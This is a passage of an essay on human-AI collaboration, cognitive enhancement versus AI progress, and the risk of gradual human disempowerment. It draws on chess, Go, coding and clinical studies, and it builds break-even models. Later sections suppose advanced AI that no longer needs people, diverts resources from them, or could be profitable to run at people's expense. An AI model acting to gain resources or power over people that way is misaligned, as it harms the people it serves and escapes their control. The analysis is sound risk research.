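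They then showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions it was least sure about. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. The improvement came mostly from questions the model had got right. Seeing its answers made no significant difference on questions it had got wrong. The participants were members of the public, and experts might have caught many more errors on the graduate-level science questions in the set.

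*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports that people's mistakes were more like the model's when they had its help. After seeing a fluent wrong answer, people find it harder to think of a different one. The seven clinical studies asked people to answer before seeing the system's view, which should protect their independence, but four still failed, so independence isn't enough.

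*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how overlap between a person's information and an AI system's limits what they gain by working together. In the model, if they draw on mostly different information, even a weak system helps the person, until it becomes so good that it does better alone. The more information they share, the stronger the system must be before it helps and the sooner it does better alone, so the period in which they can achieve more together gets shorter. For example, a doctor who has examined the patient keeps an advantage over software that has seen only the scan, but she loses some of it when the software can also read her notes.

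### The rise and decline of mixed teams in chess

Chess players worked with AI before most other people did. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The computers prevented the tactical mistakes that usually separated the two, so Topalov, the weaker player, gained more.

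A 2005 chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in running the machines. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position and when to make it search deeper.

In 2014, teams of humans and chess programs still had an edge over programs playing alone. Kevin Kelly's *The Inevitable* (2016) reports a tournament that year in which the teams won 53 games and the programs won 42. Programs have kept improving since then, while human players have not. Against an engine rated some 800 points above the world's best player, a human who prefers a different move is nearly always wrong. If 99.9% of the engine's moves are sound, a human partner improves its play only if the share of its bad moves she corrects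 is more than 999 times the share of its good moves she spoils.

Correspondence chess is the main competition in which people and engines still play as teams. Players may consult engines and take days over a move, and almost every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. This does not by itself show that people contribute nothing, because most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they are right, no person or engine could beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

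Research on the board game Go suggests that people can still contribute when an AI is stronger overall. In 2022 Tony Wang and his colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This revealed that KataGo misjudged the danger to large groups of stones arranged in a ring, which a beginner could see. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play. KataGo's errors were rare, but people hardly ever make errors of that kind, so a person who knew about them could add a great deal.

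### How much of the thinking the machine does

Other researchers measure the partnership by who does the work. Fulbright and Walters (2022), in *Synthetic Expertise*, define an augmentation factor:

augmentation factor = cognitive work done by the AI system / cognitive work done by the person.

The augmentation factor is the AI system's work divided by the person's. It is 0 for someone who works alone and 1 when the two do equal amounts, and it has no upper limit. If a lawyer does 20 units of work on a contract and an AI system does 10, her factor is 0.5. If she does 5 units next time and the system does 25, the factor rises tenfold to 5, although the contract may be no better and she is contributing less. Fulbright and Walters recognise that the factor is meaningless once the person does nothing, because it means dividing by zero. But even when the person does some of the work, a high factor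 may describe either someone whom AI has made far more capable or someone it has almost replaced.

Fulbright (2022), in *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation*, concedes that cognitive work is very hard to measure and suggests measuring its results instead, using two measures. Cognitive accuracy is the tendency to produce the kind of answer one wants, and cognitive precision is the tendency to produce only that kind. Neither measures correctness, since a correct answer may not be the kind one wants.

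To demonstrate the measures, Fulbright gave 46 students ten minutes to solve a problem at a shooting range, where fragments of clay targets were damaging the grass. He wanted solutions that changed the targets, such as making them from fertiliser, rather than more obvious ones, such as covering the field with a net. A third of the students had no help. The others received five or ten suggestions drawn from the study of patents, such as using a disposable object. The experiment used these expert suggestions in place of an AI system.

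Solutions of the preferred kind made up 27% of the total without help, 40% with five suggestions and 47% with ten. Fulbright reports the rise from 27% to 47% as a 74% increase in cognitive accuracy, and the fall in other solutions from 73% to 53% as a 27% increase in cognitive precision. These are the same result expressed in two ways, because the two shares always add up to 100%. The percentage increases also depend heavily on the starting point. A rise from 90% to 95% would count as a 6% gain in accuracy and a 50% gain in precision.

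Fulbright had chosen the suggestions to steer students towards the targets, so the experiment shows that people can use helpful suggestions, but not whether students and an AI system would do better together than the system alone.

### Programmers at work

Laboratory tasks last minutes, and few require people to live with the results. Software companies provide better evidence about everyday work because they record every change to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 that AI should double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which someone normally reviews before it takes effect.

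The company did not reach its target until the tenth month, and announcing the target made almost no difference. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising as they used it more. This is a reason to distrust short experiments, which may measure people before they have learned to use the tools.

Pull requests can double without useful work doubling, because an engineer with a target to meet can split one change into two. The load on each reviewer also doubled, and within months automated reviewers were covering more of the changes than people were. Suppose an engineer spends 8 hours a week reviewing. To review with the same care, she would need 16 hours for twice as many changes and 80 for ten times as many. At some point she has to read less carefully or let AI check what AI has written. If the AI reviewer shares blind spots with the AI that wrote the code,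 it will miss some errors that a person would have caught.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI coding tools. Commits, the sets of changes a developer saves, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had agents they could direct step by step, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases, the finished versions that reach users, rose by only about 30%, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 summary. App stores gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

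Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the work that still depend on people, such as deciding what to build and whether it is ready. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number describes how easily one can replace the other. At 0, extra AI is useless without extra human effort, like extra left shoes without right ones, and high values mean that either will do. In a simple model where the two matter equally and both start at 1, an elasticity of 0.25 means

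output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI's contribution rises to 2.8 while human effort stays at 1, output rises by only 24%, and even unlimited AI would raise it by only 26%. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't speed up limits the total gain. The equal weights are invented, but the result is not far from the 30% that Demirer and colleagues found.

Estimates for programmers as a whole are smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) describes a study of 160,000 developers in which AI wrote about 29% of new functions (the building blocks of programs) in one popular programming language in the United States. The researchers estimated that this increased developers' code output by 3.6%.

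These bottlenecks are good news for people in one respect, because they show that AI can't yet do the whole job. An AI system working alone would presumably have released even less that anyone wanted. But the bottlenecks will last only as long as people are better than AI at the remaining steps. If a company trusted AI to approve its own releases, it would remove the bottleneck and no longer need a person for that step.

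### Skills that fade or never form

A person can correct an AI system only if she can still do some of the work herself. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues examined four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

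The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a decline of this size within months would be alarming. But the study compared two periods, and AI may not have been the only thing that changed. The clinics recorded 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Trials have generally found that such software raises detection, yet when the doctors used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it before. Busier doctors or healthier patients could account for some of the fall, and loss of skill may account for the rest.

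Loss of vigilance could produce the same result without any loss of skill. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists it as one way people fail when they work with AI, since they stop looking for errors after seeing many accurate answers. A doctor who expects a coloured box to appear around each growth may search less actively on days without them.

Beginners risk never acquiring the skill at all. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a software library they didn't know, and gave half of the programmers an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without it. Those who had used AI scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI system's work. Using AI didn't save a significant amount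 of time.

The AI users who learned well asked the assistant conceptual questions or had it explain the code it had written, while the lowest scorers mostly let it do the task. The participants chose their own way of working, so perhaps the keener learners asked better questions. A larger experiment by Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues (2025) is more convincing because the researchers decided which kind of help each class received. Nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot. These students did 48% better during practice than students with no chatbot, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did far better during practice than those with no chatbot, and about as well in the exam.

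Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) found signs of lasting improvement in a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose software suggested replies. With the software, workers resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained most. When it broke down, those who had used it for some time still handled problems faster than they had before getting it. They had apparently picked up phrases and solutions from the best workers, whose conversations the AI system had learned from. But these workers read and often edited each reply before sending it. Workers whose software sends the replies itself get no such practice, and may have less bargaining power over pay.

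Go players have also improved. Minkyu Shin and his colleagues (2023) used a strong program to evaluate more than 5 million professional moves made since 1950. The quality of human play had hardly changed for decades, then rose after the program AlphaGo defeated a leading professional in 2016. Players began to make more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years. Professionals use AI to prepare and then play without it, so they have to understand what they learned from it. They are stronger than any earlier generation, but the best programs still beat them easily in ordinary play.

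## Would enhanced people catch up with AI or speed it up?

Like Go professionals, enhanced people would be trying to catch up with AI that keeps improving, and some would speed up that improvement by working at AI companies.

### The cyborg horse

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement can't keep people level with unrestrained AI. They compare enhanced people to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year of the Model T. A horse with enough machinery in it could in principle keep up with the fastest racing car. But nobody would have built such a horse before the car or around the same time, even if they had started work on it twenty years before the first mass-market car.

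The comparison is about the order in which technologies arrive. A car designer can choose any materials and layout, while someone improving a horse has to keep it alive. Anyone who knows enough about engines to build the fast horse probably knew enough to build the car some time earlier.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that AI could use the same improvements. If an implant let a person download experiences and control ten computers at once, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster with a million computers.

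The analogy has limits. A horse and a car compete only on speed, while people and AI systems can each do things that the other can't. People can also use AI, much as a rider can buy a car, but a person using AI does better than the AI alone only while the person has something to add. People also design AI, whereas horses did not design the Model T. Clemmensen made the same objection to Bailey's raccoon analogy in 1998. It counts against enhancement as well as for it, because enhanced people would design better AI.

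### Rising resistance

Bostrom's 2014 book gives a reason to expect biology to fall behind that doesn't depend on an analogy. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the book's fourth chapter, reproduces his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If a team doubles its effort but further gains become twice as hard to achieve, progress stays at the same rate.

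| Method | Bostrom's view of its resistance |
|---|---|
| Nutrition and public health | Rises steeply |
| Drugs | Rises, though some easy gains may remain |
| Genetic methods | Falls as techniques improve, then rises |
| Better organisations | Already high |
| AI software | Hard to judge, possibly very low |
| AI hardware | Possibly low, since a project can buy more |

Iodised salt greatly benefits children who lack iodine, but more iodine doesn't help those who already get enough. People everywhere try to make organisations work better, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive a year. Genetic methods have more room for gains, but the children need time to grow up.

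Bostrom expected AI to outpace people once it did most of the work of improving itself. A participant in *SRG 4*, an earlier discussion in the same reading group, asked whether the argument would also apply to people. Improving people is an intellectual activity, so an extremely intelligent person could produce even more intelligent people, who could do the same again. Another participant thought the argument applied to people about as well as it did to AI. But each human generation would have to grow up and study before it could improve the next, so two rounds might take fifty years, while AI developers release new models every few months.

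Bostrom suggested that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the whole internet or running on more hardware. The notes on the fourth chapter are sceptical of this AI half of his case, because developers would probably use both advantages long before their systems reached human level. Developers have done so, but AI has still kept improving quickly. The biological half of his case has held up well, since stimulants and training have so far produced small, narrow gains.

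### How enhanced people could speed up AI

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt collects ways human intelligence amplification (HIA) might increase the danger from AI. He has in mind gains of 30 or 50 IQ points, and he doesn't believe every argument he lists.

He separates "Red" research, which scales up proven ideas in huge training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Blue research lacks difficult ideas more than it lacks money, so it would gain most from more intelligent people. It is also hard to regulate, because inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use but can't find a mathematician working on a laptop that way. Red research would gain less directly, but it offers money and status, so it would attract many of the enhanced. Its leaders might also speed up their work if they feared enhanced rivals would overtake them.

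Regulation would speed up least. Persuading a legislature takes meetings, explanations and time for people to change their minds, and most legislators would be unenhanced adults.

He makes a similar argument about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Developers who want a more capable AI can try many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. Alignment researchers can run fewer informative experiments, because the most important problems may appear only in systems that don't exist yet. They also have to understand many earlier failures before they can choose a promising direction. A large number of somewhat more intelligent people would therefore help AI development more than they would help alignment.

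If alignment research is already behind, enhancement could make things worse even if it sped up alignment and AI development equally. Suppose alignment needs another 40 years of work and dangerous AI needs 20. If everyone works 25% faster, alignment needs 32 years and dangerous AI needs 16. Dangerous AI still comes first, and it arrives four years sooner.

Research into enhancement could speed up AI before it enhances anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares worry in a footnote on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that, if neuroscientists began to work out how brains store thoughts, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before the neuroscientists could finish their work.

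### A break-even model

Suppose a one-time enhancement makes everyone permanently 20% more productive, including AI researchers, and AI progresses 5% faster as a result. If AI's output had been doubling every four months, it would now double every 3.8 months.

The effects are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. People gain log₂(1.2), or about 0.263 of a doubling, immediately. AI used to gain a quarter of a doubling each month and now gains 5% more, an extra 0.0125. It therefore cancels the human gain after 0.263 / 0.0125, or about 21 months. In general,

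break-even time = D × log₂(k) / s,

where D is AI's original doubling time, k is the increase in human productivity and s is the increase in the speed of AI progress, written as a fraction. The top of the fraction is the time the enhancement would buy if it had no effect on AI.

If people and AI start with equal output, AI's output as a multiple of people's is:

| Months later | No enhancement | With enhancement |
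|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 21 | 38 | 38 |
| 24 | 64 | 66 |
| 36 | 512 | 583 |

Enhancement makes the gap narrower than it would otherwise have been for the first 21 months, and wider after that. People don't catch up in either column. After three years, enhancement has changed the ratio by 14%, while ordinary AI progress has changed it by a factor of 512. On these numbers, the dispute over whether enhancement narrows or widens the gap is about a small effect.

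The answer also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose people produce 10 units a day and AI produces 40. Enhancement gives people 2 extra units, and the faster AI gains 2 extra units in a little over three months. The difference would begin to widen at about that point, while the ratio would show a benefit for another year and a half.

### How much faster would AI progress?

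The 5% is an assumption. AI researchers spend some of their time thinking and some of it waiting for computers to finish experiments, so Amdahl's law applies to them too. If the enhancement speeds up only the thinking by 20%, and the doubling time starts at four months, the results are:

| Share of research time that is human thinking | AI progress speeds up by | Break-even |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 20% | 5 months |
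| Half | 9% | 12 months |
| 29% | 5% | 21 months |
| 10% | 1.7% | 62 months |

A 5% effect is therefore reasonable if human thinking takes up a bit more than a quarter of the time. Thinking would take up less if computing power is so scarce that researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. But the calculation ignores the possibility that more intelligent researchers might choose better experiments and waste less computing power.

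A narrow enhancement may have only a small effect. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If employees spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, which hardly helps them build the next improvement. A drug that only sped up recall would have the same problem. *Superintelligence 6* also compares government spending on renewable energy since the 1970s with measures of technical progress. Spending rose steeply around 1980, but progress barely sped up. This is only one case, though it was picked before seeing the data, and money is not the same as talent. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more research effort produces proportionally faster progress.

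AI now does part of the research. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to this, though it considered the share very uncertain.

The effect of enhancement depends on how human and AI research combine. If they simply add up, enhanced people soon matter less. When people and AI each contribute 100 units of research, a 20% human gain raises the total by 10%. When AI contributes 1,900, the same gain raises it by 1%. A forum post, *the next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, quotes a forecast that points in this direction, with the combined research labour of people and AI growing far faster than before even if AI progress slowed a hundredfold.

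But if people still have to do certain steps, such as deciding which results to believe, enhancing those people matters more as AI speeds up everything else, because the human steps take a larger share of the remaining time. Software companies seem to be in this position, since their releases have increased much less than their code.

AI may eventually take over the human steps in research. The effect of enhancement on the gap would then depend on how fast AI improves afterward. Suppose AI takes over after 12 months, by which time enhanced researchers have brought it forward by 5% of a year, or 0.6 months. If AI's output keeps doubling every four months, that head start is worth 0.15 of a doubling. This is less than the 0.263 of a doubling that people gained, so the gap stays narrower than it would have been without enhancement. But if AI then improves itself so quickly that its output doubles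 every two months, the same head start is worth 0.3 of a doubling, and the gap is wider than it would have been.

### Foresight and haste

Bostrom accepts that enhancement would bring machine superintelligence sooner. An article in The Conversation, connected with a public question-and-answer session he gave, says this is because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. The article also says enhancement would still be beneficial on balance, because more competent people would oversee the transition.

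The reason, from chapter 14 of Bostrom's book, is that engineers could create superintelligent AI by trial and error, while making it safe might require planning, mathematical ability and foresight, as McAleese (2022) explains in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*. More intelligent people might also be better at taking an abstract danger seriously. The principle of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones appears on both sides of the dispute in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's arguments. Enhancement is both a possible path to superintelligence and a way to prepare for it, so the principle alone can't settle the dispute.

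Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument can want enhancement even if they expect it to widen the gap between people and AI, as long as the AI is safe.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that each year of alignment research lowers the chance by about one percentage point. If such an AI arrives after 20 years, the risk is 30%. If enhancement makes alignment research 20% faster and AI development 5% faster, the AI arrives after about 19 years, in which researchers have done almost 23 years' worth of alignment work, and the risk is about 27%. If AI development instead speeds up by 20% and alignment research by 5%, the risk is 32.5%. If both speed up equally, it stays at 30%. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, but in his model, whether enhancement raises or lowers the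 risk depends only on which kind of research it speeds up more.

In his earlier post, tsvibt argues that enhancement would mostly help beneficial projects. Helping is harder than causing harm, just as surgery takes more skill than wounding someone with a knife. Beneficial projects therefore need more ideas, especially when people can't learn from a failed first attempt. More intelligent AI researchers might also recognise the danger of what they are building, just as people who understand infection fear a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, even though they can't see the virus. And if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, there would be less reason to gamble on AI to do it.

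tsvibt also uses the reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the best one, so a higher level is probably better. He admits that this isn't really a proof, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* makes the good counterargument that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a quick change in either direction could do harm.

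There is some evidence that very intelligent people don't automatically see the danger from AI. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 (estimates in the exchange ranged from one million to eleven million), yet almost none of them work on reducing the risk. The commenter concluded that strategic competence has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. That goes a little too far, since people with an IQ of 100 mostly don't work on the problem either, and some very intelligent people may have heard the arguments and rejected them.

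The researcher Luke Muehlhauser has made the related point that more intelligent people aren't necessarily more rational. According to *How high do you think state risks are at the moment?*, the reading group's discussion of chapter 14, he expected enhancement to be harmful, largely because of Yudkowsky's claim that economic growth increases the risk from AI. Yudkowsky favours enhancement, but only after AI development has stopped. The two positions are compatible because speeding up all research is much less dangerous when AI research isn't allowed.

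Nobody has a good measurement of which research would benefit more from enhancement. Much of today's talent goes to companies that are making AI more capable, and enhanced people would probably go there too unless something changed.

### Raising the ceiling

The break-even model treats enhancement as a gain in output, but some enhancements might let people understand things they couldn't before. In another post, tsvibt argues that methods which improve alertness or focus, or reduce the need for sleep, can be useful but are unlikely to raise the limit on how complex an idea a person can grasp or invent. A student who can concentrate for ten hours instead of six has time to reread a difficult proof but may still not follow it.

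Large gains in general intelligence also disproportionately increase the number of exceptional people. On a normal curve, about one person in 31,600 has an IQ of 160 or more, which is at least 4 SD above average. Suppose a random 10% of a population gains 0.5 SD. Those who started at least 3.5 SD above average, about one in 4,300, reach 160. People with an IQ of 160 or more become about seven times as common in the enhanced group and 1.6 times as common in the whole population. If instead a random 1% gains 3 SD, everyone in that group who started at least 1 SD above average, about one in six, reaches 160, and their total number in the population rises about fiftyfold.

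| Country of 100 million people | People with an IQ of 160 or more |
|---|---|
| No enhancement | 3,200 |
| 10% of people gain 0.5 SD | 5,200 |
| 1% of people gain 3 SD | 162,000 |

The figures are based on the assumptions that the normal curve holds at its extremes and that the treatment works as well on brilliant people as on everyone else. They also apply only to gains in general intelligence, so a stimulant that improves recall by 0.4 SD doesn't belong in the table. tsvibt says no current method realistically gives an average gain of even 0.5 SD in general intelligence.

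He has other doubts about his case. He calls his distinction between weak and strong methods muddled and says he hasn't researched the article thoroughly. Several weak treatments might add up if they acted on different parts of the brain, which would fit Thomson's model of g as the product of many separate processes. A weak method that clearly worked might also attract money to stronger ones, or make people less eager for AI by giving them another source of hope.

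Only general enhancement could bring tasks that are now beyond human understanding within reach, if any exist. But it still has the break-even problem. If it made people three times as productive and AI progress 30% faster, the human gain would equal 6.3 months of AI progress, and the extra AI progress would cancel it in 6.3 / 0.3, or 21 months, as before.

### Embryo selection and the wait for children

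The most developed proposal for general enhancement is embryo selection. A couple creates several embryos through in vitro fertilisation. A laboratory reads each embryo's DNA and scores it using many genetic variants that are each weakly associated with intelligence. The couple then chooses the embryo with the highest score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, calculated an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos instead of one at random. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies between a couple's embryos with a standard deviation (SD) of 7.5 points and that the laboratory could predict it perfectly. The best of ten is on average 1.54 SD above the mean, and 1.54 × 7.5 is about 11.5. Each additional embryo adds less than the one before, so choosing the best of a hundred would raise the average gain only to 18.8 points.

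Real predictions are much less accurate. If a score predicts a share r² of the variation in IQ across a population, then

average gain from the best of ten ≈ 16.3 × √(r²).

If a genetic score explains 50% of the variation in intelligence, selecting embryos with it gives the original estimate of 11.5 IQ points. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern put an upper limit of about 9 points on selection that uses common genetic variants, which he thought could explain at least 33% of the variation. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt cites an existing score that explains more than 12%, which would give a gain of about 5.7 points. The actual gain is probably lower, because such scores partly reflect differences between families, and a couple's embryos all belong to the same family.

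Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over 50 years. They thought the effects could be much larger with eggs and sperm made from stem cells, because a laboratory could then select over several generations without waiting for anyone to be born. tsvibt estimates that methods of this kind could add 50 IQ points. Nobody can do this yet. The main obstacle is that a cell with the chosen genes must also carry the right chemical marks, which control when genes are active, for the embryo to develop normally.

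After that, the child has to grow up, so someone conceived today would start research in 20 to 25 years. An AI trend that doubled every four months would double 60 times in 20 years, which is far beyond what anyone can sensibly project. Commenters on *HIA and X-risk part 2* disagreed about how long the technology would take to develop. One guessed that gains of 20 to 30 points were about 50 years away, because doctors would want to see a lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before trying anything stronger. Someone suggested in reply that $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong method in 5 to 10 years, not counting the time the children need to grow up.

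Editing the genes of adult brains would avoid the wait. But many of the relevant genes act in childhood, and the editing tools damage DNA and are difficult to deliver to enough brain cells. tsvibt considers 2 or 3 SD an optimistic limit. He also thinks there is a substantial chance that advanced AI will take several decades, in which case even slow methods would be worth speeding up.

### Stopping AI first

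In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares propose that governments stop the development of more advanced AI and use the time partly to make some people more intelligent. In the break-even model, a halt removes the downside of enhancement, because people gain something while AI gains nothing. Enhancing people to keep up with AI also becomes practical if nobody is building more advanced AI.

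Some advocates of enhancement want enhanced people to solve the alignment problem, not compete with superintelligence, because they think today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from a false one. Alchemists similarly felt close to making gold when they weren't. People one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were fooling themselves. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, unlike an AI.

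More intelligence would not necessarily bring this kind of self-knowledge. Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thinking, as *If Anyone Builds It* emphasises, but he then spent much of the rest of his life on a unified theory of physics that didn't work.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it very uncertain whether enhancement on this scale is possible, and they describe it as one of several options that people should explore during a halt. They accept that a group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, and recommend choosing visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and placing them in a well-designed institution. They also say the researchers would need years or decades to solve the problem, so the plan can't run alongside an AI race. They ask people who reject enhancement to support the halt anyway.

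The halt is the hardest part because it would have to cover every country that could build advanced AI and last through both the development of the enhancement and the research that follows. The distinction between Red and Blue research adds to the difficulty. Governments could close the large data centres, but someone with an ordinary computer could keep looking for better methods, and enhanced people would be unusually good at finding them. Chips might also keep improving. McAleese warns that cheap, powerful hardware would let more groups build superintelligent AI, including groups that couldn't afford a safety team. A halt that didn't also restrict hardware could therefore leave the world in more danger when it ended than when it began.

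A long delay would also leave people alive now at greater risk of dying before AI can help them. *Superintelligence 27* notes that this gives someone who cares mainly about them a reason to want AI sooner. Bostrom has since developed this argument. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, he calculates that launching superintelligence could raise people's expected lifespan even with up to a 97% chance of causing extinction, because a small chance of radically longer life can outweigh the few decades people would otherwise have. In his model, the best delay is usually months or single-digit years. It is longer when safety research progresses at an intermediate rate, since waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast.

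The calculation leaves out future generations, whom Yudkowsky and Soares also count among the losses from extinction. But even someone who accepts the calculation could support a halt of a few years to try treatments that work on adults, whereas embryo selection would need a halt of more than twenty years.

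## What a changed gap would mean for power

The chess program Stockfish has outplayed every human for years, but it has no power over them. It owns nothing, nobody obeys it, and its users can switch it off. AI doesn't gain power over people just because the gap in ability widens, and narrowing the gap isn't enough to protect them. The gap matters for power when it changes how much people and AI each need the other, how well each can keep track of the other, how much work each can do, or which people get ahead of others.

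### Do institutions still need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because they can't run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP is paid to workers, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Consumers have money mostly because they can do useful work, and that money gives companies a reason to make what consumers want. A government funded by taxes on wages gains from educating its citizens. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police, who may refuse to fire on a crowd.

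Voting, strikes and boycotts also influence institutions, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on human work may matter more, and that people overlook it because every society has had it. If AI did the work instead, people could lose influence gradually without any AI system seizing power. Each company or ministry would replace people because its rivals were doing so. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that people would keep their voting rights while institutions treated human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and worked around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

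Enhancement might make workers harder to replace, but only at wages no higher than the cost of having AI do the same work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites economists who conclude that once AI can do every task, wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work for £4 of computing. An employer who cares only about cost won't pay her more than £4 an hour. If a drug makes her 20% faster, the limit rises to £4.80, but if the cost of computing then halves, it falls to £2.40.

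Accuracy is worth more when mistakes are expensive. Suppose an AI system makes two errors in a 40-hour week, a worker makes one, and each error costs the employer £200. If the system costs £160 a week to run, its total cost is £560, so the employer can pay the worker up to £9 an hour before the system becomes cheaper. Halving her errors raises that limit to £11.50. But if the system improves until it also makes one error every two weeks, the limit falls to £4.

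Wages may grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them, as they do in a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present. Enhanced people would probably gain most while wages are growing, when the tasks that still need people limit how fast the rest of the work gets done. Software companies may be at this stage now, since their releases lag far behind the code they produce.

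*Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of people and AI before they compete against AI alone. A careful, cognitively enhanced reviewer could be valuable on such a team. But a team whose human members approve everything the AI suggests may work faster and win the customers, even if its work reflects human values less well.

Some jobs might survive because customers want a person. Mohseni reports Sam Altman's view that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. Enhancement matters less in such jobs, such as a priest's at a funeral, because customers value the worker for being human more than for being fast. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that because the amount of AI is limited, there could be well-paid work for people even if AI is better at everything. But he notes that if energy can be turned into more computing, it might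 be profitable to starve people to make more AI.

Mohseni's own model treats people and AI as two parties who divide a fixed stock of resources. Without people's help, the AI can produce only a fraction θ of what it could with all the resources and their help, so it gains from cooperation only if people take less than 1 − θ of the resources. AI also makes resources s times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, both sides can gain only when

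θ < 1 − 1/s,

assuming that a share of 1/s is also enough to keep human workers and institutions going.

If s is 4, people need a quarter of the resources, and a deal is possible as long as the AI could produce less than 75% of its potential output alone. If enhancement doubled s to 8, people would need only an eighth, and the limit would rise to 87.5%. Enhancement would preserve people's bargaining position for longer, but once the AI could do everything alone, no value of s would make a deal possible. Even when a deal is possible, people might not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have without one. That could be less than they had before AI if they lost land or energy to it.

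In the model, people who have lost this leverage must either be able to make the AI much worse off or rely on it to care about them. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the care they need approaches perfect alignment as it becomes more capable. This wouldn't follow if people's productivity grew as fast as the AI's capability, but a one-time enhancement can't sustain that growth. Mohseni assumes rather than proves that AI will become independent of people, and it might not if new tasks for people keep appearing.

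The closest real evidence comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue and so need their citizens less. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, warns that governments funded by AI would likewise lose their reason to look after citizens. It exaggerates in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those countries are better evidence that a government can support its citizens quite generously while giving them little say in government. Citizens who live on payments from AI profits could be in the same position, even if enhancement helps them think faster.

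Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts treat society as sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People interpret their situation, organise and fight back, and conflict could slow or reverse the trend. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth trend. But a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most leverage early on, while employers still need their work. Enhancement might extend that period, but it would help only if people used the time to secure rights that could survive after it ended.

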